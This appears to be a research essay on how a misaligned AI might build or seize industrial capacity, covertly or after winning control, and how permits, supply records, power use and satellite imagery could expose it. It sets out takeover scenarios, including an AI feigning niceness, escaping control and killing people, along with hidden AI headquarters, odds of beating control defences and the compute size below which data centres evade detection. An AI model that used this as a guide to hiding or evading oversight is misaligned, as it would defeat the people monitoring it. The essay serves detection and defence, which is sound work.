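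If the most profitable plan and the AI's own plan call for the same purchases until the final step, no one could tell them apart by inspecting the factory before that step. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AIs and the amount of money AIs spend without supervision. These figures could not reveal a hidden purpose, but a government could use them to limit how much control AIs have without first having to prove what goals any of them has.

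## The view that little needs to be built before control is won

An AI that could take control first and build afterwards would have no large project to hide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described events in this order in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists four phases. In the first, researchers make a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. In the second, the AI takes over most of the work of improving itself and becomes far more capable than people. In the third, covert preparation, it forms a long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes from human control if it has to. It acts openly only in the last phase, overt implementation, which it might begin by killing people so that nobody can oppose it.

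The construction happens in this last phase. Bostrom imagines nanotech factories covering the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors, supercomputing centres and rocket launchers, "perhaps within days or weeks". Everyone still alive would notice construction on this scale, but by then noticing would not help them.

The covert phase can be small because Bostrom assumes that the AI already has extraordinary abilities. He lists six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so most of the argument depends on whether an AI could get that far ahead. Bostrom also limits his forecast to an AI that has no intellectual peers and faces no effective safety measures. In a review of the book,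 the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a man and a mouse, and Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more certain than Bostrom. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that people who have a rogue superintelligence as an opponent have essentially already lost. They don't think an AI that could kill everyone would make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last second. If they are right, people shouldn't expect to catch such an AI while it is still building a robot factory.

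### A headquarters on rented property

Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI is much cleverer than a person. He thinks the secret headquarters in his scenario could be a relatively modest property and still house a huge population of AIs that make money, do research and recruit more human allies. It could be underground or spread over many sites. Some of it might be on a company's servers, where the AIs would appear to be working for it.

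Karnofsky also considers a world in which people let AI use only a small share of the available computing power. A single AI that broke into enough servers could make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people and use its earnings to rent more computers. To an outsider, this might look like a small trading firm.

How modest the property could be depends on how much computing each AI needs. A thousandth of the hardware that runs Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would run a few hundred thousand. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI with human abilities might need only one chip. If a chip and its cooling use about a kilowatt, a thousand such AIs would need a megawatt, as much as an ordinary factory might use. But Byrnes notes that some people expect controlling a single robot to take 10,000 chips. At that rate, a thousand robots would need ten gigawatts, the output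 of about ten large nuclear reactors.

The AIs in the headquarters would still have to defeat everyone else. Karnofsky suggests that they might build overwhelming amounts of military equipment, take over other people's computer systems, or develop extremely powerful weapons. Building that much equipment would be a large industrial project that many people would see, so only the other two options fit the view that little needs to be built.

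An AI could also take over institutions and leave the building to people. A commenter on Turchin's 2023 post pointed out that police officers arrest someone when the computer shows a warrant, and that most people with jobs do what they are told. An AI that controlled the instructions could get its robots later. Byrnes gave the example of Stalin, who became dictator without superhuman intelligence. A critic replied that Stalin had waited a long time, already had power as General Secretary, and could leave the logistics to others such as Trotsky. Stalin's case supports Byrnes in that he didn't have to build an economy before taking power, but his rise took years and his rivals saw much of it.

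### One robot and a roof of solar panels

An AI that killed or disabled most people would still need electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips. Turchin thought this dependence would hold it back. One reader answered that a clever AI could keep running on what people left behind, starting with a single robot and a roomful of equipment connected to rooftop solar panels.

In Byrnes's scenario, the AI runs on one server and operates one robot by remote control. The robot builds a crude second robot, perhaps from car parts, and the two build two more. They also collect solar panels and chips, and each additional chip can run another copy of the AI. The robots repair one another, and eventually there are enough to start making chips.

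Byrnes assumes that the AI can find good chips in ordinary houses and many more in data centres, and that the chips will last for decades if it keeps them clean and cool. Rooftop solar panels last 25 to 30 years. Many home systems switch off when the grid fails, so a robot would have to rewire them, perhaps using car batteries. He points out that students have built a remotely operated robot for about $20,000 that can do physical work such as vacuuming and cooking a meal. He concedes that the AI would need a long time before it could run a chip industry, but it could take as long as it liked because nobody would be left to stop it.

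A reader of Turchin's post thought the robot and its panels would wear out first, because modern supply chains are so complex. Byrnes replied that companies design supply chains to be cheap, not simple. For example, leading chip plants print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which requires very complicated machines. Electron-beam machines are much simpler and do the same job far more slowly, but an AI that could accept the delay could fill warehouses with them. That might solve the printing problem, but a chip plant also needs very pure materials, dozens of other processes, and the tacit knowledge that Lee thought would take decades to recover.

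Another critic expected the power grid to collapse within days, and guessed that without an automated economy an AI would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots. Byrnes replied that the AI in his scenario used solar panels so that it would not need a grid. The critic then agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and with difficulty. The two had partly assumed different starting points, and neither had tested how much a robot could salvage.

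Copying also causes problems. One reader suspected that each new robot would be less reliable and less precise than the robot that built it, and that the work would wear out the original. A simple model shows why this could be fatal. Let *R* be the average number of working copies a robot makes before it breaks down. If *R* stays below 1, the line dies out, and one robot leads on average to a total of

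1 / (1 − *R*)

robots, counting itself. With *R* = 0.9, that is ten. If *R* is above 1, the population can grow, but the first robot might still break before it has made a copy. Suppose the number of copies varies randomly around an average of 1.5, following a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events). The chance *q* that the line dies out is then the smaller solution of

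*q* = e^(1.5(*q* − 1)),

which is about 42%. Ten robots starting independently would all fail only about 0.02% of the time. Turchin thought that one robot would probably not succeed but that ten or a thousand would have a better chance, and a single factory might already have a thousand.

Loss of precision makes *R* fall with each generation. If *R* starts at 1.5 and drops by 10% each time, it is below 1 by the fifth generation. Salvage would slow the decline, because a robot can take a finished bearing out of a car instead of making one. Human toolmakers have long made tools more accurate than the ones they started with, for instance by scraping three metal plates against one another until all three are flat, but they have good hands and a lot of practice.

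Killing everyone and relying on salvage would be risky for the AI, and one reader noted that it would be safer to become self-sufficient first. A patient AI could let companies build its robots. The salvage argument matters more for timing, because if it is right, an AI could survive without people long before it had its own industry.

### Factories the size of a cell

Nanotechnology would give the AI the shortcut past heavy industry that Cotra allowed for. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes molecular nanotechnology, an idea from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, as using tiny mobile "assemblers" to bond atoms into chosen patterns. In theory, assemblers could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Existing nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes are much less ambitious, since nobody can program them to make large objects.

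Yudkowsky and Soares argue from biology that something like this is possible. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they describe algae as solar-powered factories about a micron wide that can double in number in less than a day. Inside each cell, ribosomes assemble proteins from genetic instructions, and living things use proteins to make other materials, such as bone. Yudkowsky and Soares think a capable designer could do better than evolution, which mostly works through small changes and relies on proteins held in shape by weak forces.

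Machines like these would run on sunlight and copy themselves to replace those that wore out. The AI would still need ordinary chips, and electricity to run them, until it could build a substitute. Growth could be very fast. A cube of water one micron across weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If a single cell of that size and its copies doubled in number every day, they would weigh roughly a tonne after 60 days. A week before that, they would weigh only about nine kilograms. Real algae slow down sooner, when they run short of nutrients or block one another's light.

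The main objection is that an AI could not design such machines by thought alone. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues that even an AI that learns from very little data can't learn from none, and that some of the missing data concerns how new molecular machines behave. Engineers can design around details they cannot predict, such as turbulence in a water pipe, but they usually need many experiments to find a reliable design. Another sceptic of nanotechnology tried to design a tiny motor without bulk metal and arrived at something much like the rotating proteins in cells. Jacob Rintamaki, in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, judged the mathematics of Drexler's later technical book good enough to be interesting, but found only a handful of relevant published experiments.

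Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would have to run experiments but doubt that these would delay it much. They expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they suggest that it could run many tests at once and untangle the results afterwards, or build devices that do the tests faster. How much time this saves depends mostly on the experiments. If they take up a share *f* of a project that would take people *T* years, and the AI speeds up the thinking *s* times and the experiments *k* times, the project takes

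*T* × [(1 − *f*)/*s* + *f*/*k*].

If experiments take up a fifth of a ten-year project, thinking 10,000 times faster without speeding up the experiments still leaves two years of work. Making the experiments ten times faster as well cuts that to about ten weeks, and making them a hundred times faster cuts it to about eight days. Nobody knows how much experiments could be sped up for a technology that does not exist yet. Yudkowsky and Soares's own institute has treated experiment time as an important limiting factor.

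In the LessWrong discussion *For FAI*, a commenter argued that nanotechnology is just one of a dozen powerful technologies an AI might develop, so at least one would probably work. If each of the twelve had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 72%. But the chances are not independent if all twelve technologies require years in a laboratory.

### What would be left to detect

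If an AI wins control before it builds much, people who monitor industry would miss the decisive phase. The robot orders, new power connections and converted plants they look for would appear only after the AI had won, or would belong to companies with no part in its plan. Before then, there might be only some rented servers, a few recruits, stolen computer access and orders to a laboratory. Turchin therefore suggested closing DNA-synthesis laboratories, or developing ways to detect hostile nanotechnology, as possible last defences.

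The AI would also have fewer chances to make a mistake, though one might be enough to stop it. In one set of tests, researchers at Redwood Research found that their best defences against a misbehaving AI worked 93% of the time. An AI that could try ten times without consequences would have about a 52% chance of getting past such a defence at least once. If its developers shut it down after the first failure, its chance would be 7%. These were tests of software rather than a takeover, but they show why it matters what people do after catching an AI.

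People may not do much even if they notice a threat. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any clear disaster to come from a weaker AI, and they imagine companies then arguing that the world needs smarter AI to prevent the next one. They note that the COVID pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory leak started it. Karnofsky thinks the authorities might see that an AI headquarters was gathering resources and still not know how large the threat was. They might also hesitate to attack it once it was well armed, just as they would hesitate to attack a small country.

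Factory monitoring would still be useful against an AI that couldn't take this route or wouldn't risk it. If the experiments take years, or salvaged robots wear out too quickly, an AI has to rely on working industry in the meantime. It would then have to build any robots and chip plants of its own while people could still shut them down.

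## How much a factory conversion changes and what records it leaves

An AI that had to rely on working industry would leave traces, and one factory conversion gives a rough idea of how large they might be. In 2026 Tesla stripped out part of its car plant in Fremont, California, and installed a production line for its humanoid robot, Optimus. Tesla did this for commercial reasons and publicised it, so the project doesn't show how well an AI could conceal a conversion. But anyone doing the same physical work would need many of the same machines, permits and workers.

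Some forecasters expect conversions like this on a much larger scale. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a very wealthy company with superintelligent AI would probably buy car factories or partner with them, because robots and cars probably use similar parts. He had in mind factories making mining and construction robots, autonomous vehicles and machine tools as well as humanoids, so that these machines could together build more factories.

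### What Tesla did at Fremont

The converted area used to make Tesla's Model S and Model X. The last ones left the line in May. Workers then removed the whole line in 46 days, according to Dnistran's *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory To Build Robots*, which took the figure from Tesla's own video. A Polish business site's article, *Tesla zlikwidowała linię Modelu S i X* (2026), describes heavy machines in the video breaking up concrete channels in the floor. On 21 October Tesla told shareholders that the new line had started production, about five and a half months after the last car.

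That is slightly faster than usual. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a full refit of a US car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Its example is Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, which took 8 to 10 months to switch from combustion-engine cars to electric ones. But Tesla already had a pilot line, and according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), it has not disclosed how many robots the new line has made. The first robots go to an internal programme that collects training data, so they aren't yet doing productive work.

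Local officials cited in Humanoid Guide's *Tesla Fremont to End Model S and X* said Tesla could reuse the building but needed new production lines and different suppliers. Tesla described Optimus as the hardest product it has had to scale up, because no supply chain existed for humanoid robots. Each robot has about 10,000 different parts. Even if Kokotajlo is right that cars and robots need similar materials and components, the owner of a converted plant would have to approach many new suppliers, each of which would keep a record of the order.

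### What outsiders could find out

Most of what the public knows about the purpose of the conversion came from Tesla, which could have kept quiet if it had wanted to hide that purpose. Musk announced the plan in January, and the City of Fremont welcomed it the same day in *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (2026). EVwire reported that Tesla later showed footage of the pilot line, with targets of a million robots a year and 12,000 jobs. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that Musk now aims for 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, about the same annual rate.

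A misaligned AI would have found the city's permit office harder to avoid. Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla, reported that the company applied for approval even to rearrange equipment on the plant's second floor. Teslarati also found other filings that named MINO, a Chinese company, as the supplier of new automation equipment. Its article *Tesla Fremont Factory appears to be getting a new tent* reported that a filing for a $750,000 tent listed the tent's 13 lights and 12 circuit breakers. These filings had nothing to do with the robot line, but they show how much detail a city can have on record about a minor change.

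A list of equipment doesn't always show what the equipment is for, and in two cases at Tesla, public records were more informative when combined with a witness's account. Teslarati's *Tesla battery pack line at Fremont takes shape, new filings show* explains that Tesla was building two battery lines on the same floor and filed them as separate projects under completely different names. Employees told Teslarati that one was for the Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup. On another occasion, a drone operator saw a nearly empty lot and very little movement at the plant, and Teslarati concluded from the permits Tesla filed that production had stopped briefly, perhaps so that workers could finish upgrading the tooling.

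Outsiders have learned less from Tesla's property leases. The company leased 375,000 square feet in Fremont during 2026 without disclosing its plans, according to Bisnow's *Tesla Signs New Fremont R&D Lease Ahead Of Optimus Robot Pivot*. Scheier (2026) reported in *Tesla grows in Silicon Valley manufacturing hub as it pivots to robots* that it was unclear whether two of the sites were for robots, cars or both, and that Tesla did not respond to questions. The leased space is only about 6% of the main plant's 6.2 million square feet. But Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots per square foot per year. At that density, the leased space could produce about 34,000 robots a year, more than twice the world's output in 2025. Tesla may have no such plan, since at least one of the sites is a research facility, but outsiders couldn't tell from the leases alone.

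At the same density, Tesla would make about 560,000 robots a year even if it used the entire plant, including the areas that still make cars. That is just over half of the million it has promised, so Tesla may be planning a much denser line, or its target may be too optimistic. An investigator could use the same calculation to check whether a suspicious plant's declared output fits its size.

Company accounts are less helpful. *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla cut its planned capital spending for 2026 from over $25 billion to over $20 billion in a quarterly filing. The total covers all of Tesla's projects, so it can change by $5 billion without showing which building is affected.

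New buildings are easier to spot than conversions like the one at Fremont, where most of the work took place under an existing roof, out of a drone's sight. Tesla plans a larger Optimus factory in Texas, where the drone operator Joe Tegtmeyer saw crews clearing and levelling the ground, according to Teslarati's *Tesla prepares to expand Giga Texas with new Optimus production plant*. He also found state filings for the robot factory and for a chip plant with a foundation of about 490,000 square feet, according to *Giga Texas Adding Optimus Factory and Chip Fab Facility*, a post on the blog of Basenor, a vendor.

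### What each change costs and who would know

Making a plant easy for machines to read costs far less than equipping them to run it. If a worker spent ten minutes labelling the storage place for each of Optimus's 10,000 parts and entering it in a database, the job would take about 1,700 hours, less than one full-time working year, and cost about $83,000 at $50 an hour. Changing the format of suppliers' parts lists is mostly programming, which an AI could do itself. Neither change normally needs a permit.

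Sensors can be cheap too. Forethought suggests that workers could carry phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI monitor the work and give advice. At $300 each, phones for 12,000 workers would cost $3.6 million, and most workers already own one.

Replacing those workers would take much more hardware, though perhaps less than people expect. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), assumes that a mass-produced robot costs $30,000, uses about a kilowatt and does the work of about four people, because it can work almost all the time. He estimates that a server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could run the AI needed to replace about 130 workers.

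On those assumptions, replacing 12,000 workers would take about 3,000 robots and 92 servers, which would cost about $130 million and use about 4 megawatts. But Binder's computing figure is the middle of a range spanning four orders of magnitude. If each worker's job needed a hundred times as much computing, the servers alone would cost $3.9 billion and use about 110 megawatts. Robots also can't yet do an assembly worker's whole job.

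The table applies these figures to a plant with 12,000 workers. The tooling cost and the durations for labels, sensors, power and chips are rough guesses.

| Change | Rough cost and duration | Record it creates | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and data formats | About $100,000; weeks | Database changes, messages to suppliers | The company and its suppliers |
| Phones, cameras and other sensors | A few million dollars; weeks to months | Purchase orders, network logs, sometimes an electrical permit | The company, sellers, sometimes the city |
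| Tooling | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more; 6–10 months | Building permits, equipment orders, import declarations | The city, equipment makers, customs |
| Power supply | Modest for 4 megawatts, far more for 110; months to years | Connection requests, meter readings | The electricity company |
| Chips | About $40 million to $4 billion; weeks to rent, longer to buy | Invoices, rental contracts | Chip sellers, cloud companies |
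| Staffing | About $840 million a year in wages; months to hire or dismiss people | Payroll taxes, job adverts, layoff notices | Tax and labour offices, unions, the workers |

Labelling is the cheapest change and leaves almost no record outside the company and its suppliers. An inspector who noticed the new labels would probably approve, since good labelling is a sign of a well-run plant. Changing the tooling involves the city, the equipment makers and often customs, and it usually means closing the line for months.

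An AI that made only the cheap changes would learn a lot about how the plant works. It would still need people to run the plant, but it could tell them what to do.

### More output from the same people

Forethought calls this stage AI-directed human labour, and thinks it could increase physical output about tenfold before robots do most of the work. The estimate multiplies three gains. The first is a factor of two from AI advice, which Forethought expects to bring average workers close to the best, who produce 1.5 to 2 times the average within a firm. The second is a factor of three from better management, because the top firms are about three times as productive as the average. The third is a factor of two from added labour, because people who lose office jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10.

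The first two gains may overlap, since top firms owe part of their productivity to good workers. Top firms may also have better machines, which advice through a phone can't supply. The third gain would leave many records, because millions of people would change jobs. Without the third gain, the increase is sixfold, and a car plant that makes six times as many cars needs nearly six times as much steel. So an AI could start directing workers while leaving few records, but lorry drivers and steel suppliers would soon notice the effects.

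Forethought expects the number of robots to initially double in about a year once robot factories take over from human workers. The most recent doubling took six years. Forethought describes the analysis as a rough research note, and the appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years".

### How fast robot production could grow

Denain and Rivière start from how many robots the world makes now. Their figures for 2025 differ enormously between types:

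| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |

The humanoid robot trend is the least reliable, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière expect growth to slow somewhat, which would put world production at roughly 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. Musk's target is for one company to be making about five times that many by then.

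Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production to see how a sudden rise in demand could affect growth. US fighter output was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. For Soviet tanks, the rate rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Growth in four-legged robots is currently about 2.3-fold a year, a doubling every 10 months. Multiplying that by 2.2 gives about fivefold growth a year, or a doubling every five months.

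Wartime governments got these results by publicly ordering whole industries to change what they made. An AI working in secret couldn't do that, so the wartime rates are a better guide to a redesign that people support than to a secret one. Even with massive US government funding, synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry.

A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, though it can take as little as 6 to 9, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an old car plant therefore saves much more time in the West than in China. To make 10 million humanoid robots a year, the world would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people.

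The supply of parts is a tighter limit at first. A typical humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, which are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output of two important types would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Tesla's target for Fremont alone is twice that, and its robot's complicated hands may need many more reducers. Supply can grow, though. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

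They assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they mostly ignore the possibility that robots will help build robots. Binder's method deals with that possibility directly.

### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Binder uses the US government's detailed input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of table in the 1930s, and military planners later used it to study how fast industry could switch to war production.

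For example, suppose a single industry makes all the machines, including its own. For every dollar of yearly output, it spends *a* = 50 cents on materials and power and *d* = 10 cents on replacing worn-out equipment. It needs *k* = 60 cents' worth of buildings and machines. If robots do the work and the industry reinvests everything it has left, it grows at the rate

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *k*,

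which here is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 / *g*, just over a year.

The real calculation replaces these three numbers with tables covering every pair of industries. If *x* lists the output of each industry, the economy can grow steadily at rate *g* when

(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *g* *K* *x*.

The left side is what remains after the industries have used up materials and replaced worn-out equipment, and the right side is the new equipment they need to grow. Only one mixture of industries allows all of them to grow together at the highest possible rate, called the von Neumann growth rate. That mixture contains far more machinery and metal production, and far fewer consumer goods, than today's economy.

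Binder then adds two industries, one for robots and one for computing, and has every other industry buy from them instead of paying wages. He also allows for construction delays. Equipment that takes *τ* years to install effectively costs *e*^(*gτ*) times as much, because the economy could have grown in the meantime. In the one-industry example, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from just over 12 months to about 16.

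With costs and delays included, Binder finds a doubling time of 1.2 years if plants run as hard as they could in an emergency, and 9 months if they never stop. If people consume part of the output, these times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years. Growth is slower at first because today's economy makes too few machines. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, energy production takes about four years to double, then about two years to double again.

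Converting existing plants speeds this up by a few months at most, even if nearly all their equipment is reusable. Most plants make things people still need, and much of the surplus capital is housing. Kokotajlo's plan could give one company a quick start, but on Binder's figures it would do little for the economy as a whole.

Binder and Forethought both estimate roughly a year, but their estimates aren't independent. Forethought thanks Binder and a colleague for suggesting one of its two methods, which compares the $2.6 trillion of value that US manufacturing produced in 2022 with the sector's $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. Both estimates also assume AI that can do any physical job.

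### Objections to the estimates

Many economists doubt that assumption because they expect "weak links", tasks that remain slow and hold back the work around them. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a model with weak links to argue that these tasks limit explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about whether any tasks remain for people.

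Binder (2026), in *AI Frontiers'* *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that a few remaining human tasks would matter less than people think. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This argument holds if the workers can learn the task and are willing to move. It is less convincing for the know-how Lee described in chip plants, where only a few people may know how to fix a particular machine.

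A commenter on Binder's first essay thought that chip production, which is complex and slow to expand, could become the main bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not in the first. Binder answered that chip plants make up a small share of the capital and that the economy could compensate for long delays by building more plants. But he had not investigated the question in detail, and he admitted that a bottleneck might be hidden within a larger industry in his tables.

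The same could happen with reducers. They are a small part of the economy, so an average for all machinery would barely reflect them. Yet Denain and Rivière found that a shortage of them could limit the whole robot industry. Their approach is better than Binder's at showing what would run out first, though Binder's is better at showing what the economy could do once it has adjusted.

Another commenter asked who would buy everything, since people don't need a new car every other day. A reply suggested that countries could keep building for an arms race, and that whoever controlled the factories might not care what people wanted. An AI with its own goals wouldn't need buyers once it had control. Before then, it would have to sell enough to keep its owners happy, so it couldn't reinvest everything and would grow more slowly than Binder's maximum.

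There are also reasons to expect faster growth. Binder assumes that factories keep using 2017 methods, which suit human workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers what happens when plants drop equipment and services that exist only for people, as the chemical works did with its walkways.

### When a redesign stops being small

Binder also has a simpler model of the transition, in which investors put a fixed amount of money each year into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If the outside money is a share *s* of today's GDP, total investment in the sector after *t* years is

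*s* × *e*^(*gt*)

as a share of today's GDP. Binder estimates that the economy would double in about five years if *s* were 13%, the share that the US now spends on buildings, equipment and housing. With only 0.1%, it would still double in about twelve.

The table below applies the formula with *g* = 0.59, the rate behind the 1.2-year doubling time, and takes US GDP as $30 trillion.

| Outside money each year | Share of GDP at the start | Sector's investment reaches 1% of GDP | It matches all physical investment today |
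|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.003% | After 9.7 years | After 14 years |
| $30 billion | 0.1% | After 3.9 years | After 8.3 years |
| $300 billion | 1% | At once | After 4.3 years |

These times assume full automation from the first day, so they are closer to a lower limit than a forecast. A $1 billion project would stay small relative to the national economy for most of a decade, then outgrow the rest of it within a few years. A $30 billion project, somewhat larger than Tesla's total planned spending for 2026, would reach 1% of GDP in about four years.

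A redesign would stand out much sooner in the market for a particular part than in GDP. A plant that made 50,000 robots a year at $30,000 each would spend $1.5 billion, or about 0.005% of US GDP. But it would need 300,000 planetary reducers a year, at six per robot, which is a tenth of what the world now makes. The AI could spread the orders among several companies or make the reducers itself, but it would then need another factory to make them, with its own machine tools and suppliers.

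## How well hidden facilities are found by satellite, power use and informants

The orders, permits and power connections that a redesign leaves behind are useful only if somebody looks for them. Nobody has yet searched for factories converted by a misaligned AI, but researchers do search for AI data centres, and they publish how many they have found and how accurate their estimates are. Governments have spent decades looking for secret nuclear plants, and it is now fairly clear how long several of them stayed hidden.

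### How researchers find a data centre

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually start their search for data centres with company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases. When they read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the site as Amazon's because its buildings looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

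Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

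The cooling units also show roughly how much electricity the site can use, because nearly all the power that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Denain, the Epoch AI researcher who co-wrote the robot production study, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team counts cooling equipment because it often has little other information about power. The calculation is

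IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead,

where IT power is what the computers themselves use, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

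Most estimates are less accurate than that. Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts probably uses between 70 and 140. The model's estimate can also be far off if someone misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the team mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

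In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, though the estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI now lists 96 sites. On average, the first 13 each added more than one percentage point of coverage, and the next 83 each added less than 0.4. The comparison is rough because the world's stock of AI chips also grew considerably in the meantime, but it suggests that each further gain in coverage will take more work.

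These percentages are not detection rates, because the team studies the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. A missing site may just be one the team hasn't looked for. Many owners had also announced their sites. The survey shows how much a small group can find from public sources when most owners aren't hiding their sites. Sites that owners try to hide are probably harder to find.

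Even after measuring a site, the researchers often can't tell who uses it. AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a given building is often secret. This secrecy would also help an AI that hid only who controlled a site.

### Checking a known site and searching for an unknown one

The Federation of American Scientists' study shows how much easier it is to check a known site than to find one. One of its two cases is a 100-megawatt data centre that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 18 days earlier showed that builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August.

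An image from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, showed some storage units and two fenced construction yards. An analyst who already knew about the data centre could recognise this as the start of it, but anyone else would have seen one of many building sites in a fast-growing city.

The other case is xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, where aerial photographs revealed gas turbines that the company had no permit for. The local utility had said one substation there would supply 150 megawatts. A second substation was about the same size in the images, so the analyst inferred that it could supply about as much, and the utility's later announcement matched the estimate. Again, the analyst knew the address and had the utility's figures for comparison.

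The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images are well suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic. Automated searches have had limited success so far. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tested seven AI models on recognising types of infrastructure from satellite data. It scored them by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged sites that really are data centres) and recall *R* (the share of data centres that the model flags):

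F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The best model scored 0.51 for data centres, compared with 0.29 for a baseline built on random features. If its precision and recall were equal, about half the sites it flagged would be wrong, and it would miss about half the real ones. The test used a simple method to adapt each model to the task, so a more thorough method might do better. But if there were many false leads, even halving them would leave many buildings to visit.

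### Why size matters so much

Whether satellites can find a hidden facility depends mainly on how much heat it has to get rid of. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) studied how an international agreement on AI could be enforced as the computing power needed to break it falls. They conclude that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss those that use less.

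| Size of site | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW (10,000 H100s) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1 MW (1,000 H100s) | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 0.1 MW (100 H100s) | Small outdoor condensers | Similar to equipment on 43% of US commercial buildings |

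The change happens at about 10 megawatts because cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers next to a small building is therefore a strong clue that it houses a data centre. A 1-megawatt data centre has no cooling towers, and a 100-kilowatt one fits in a 12-metre container.

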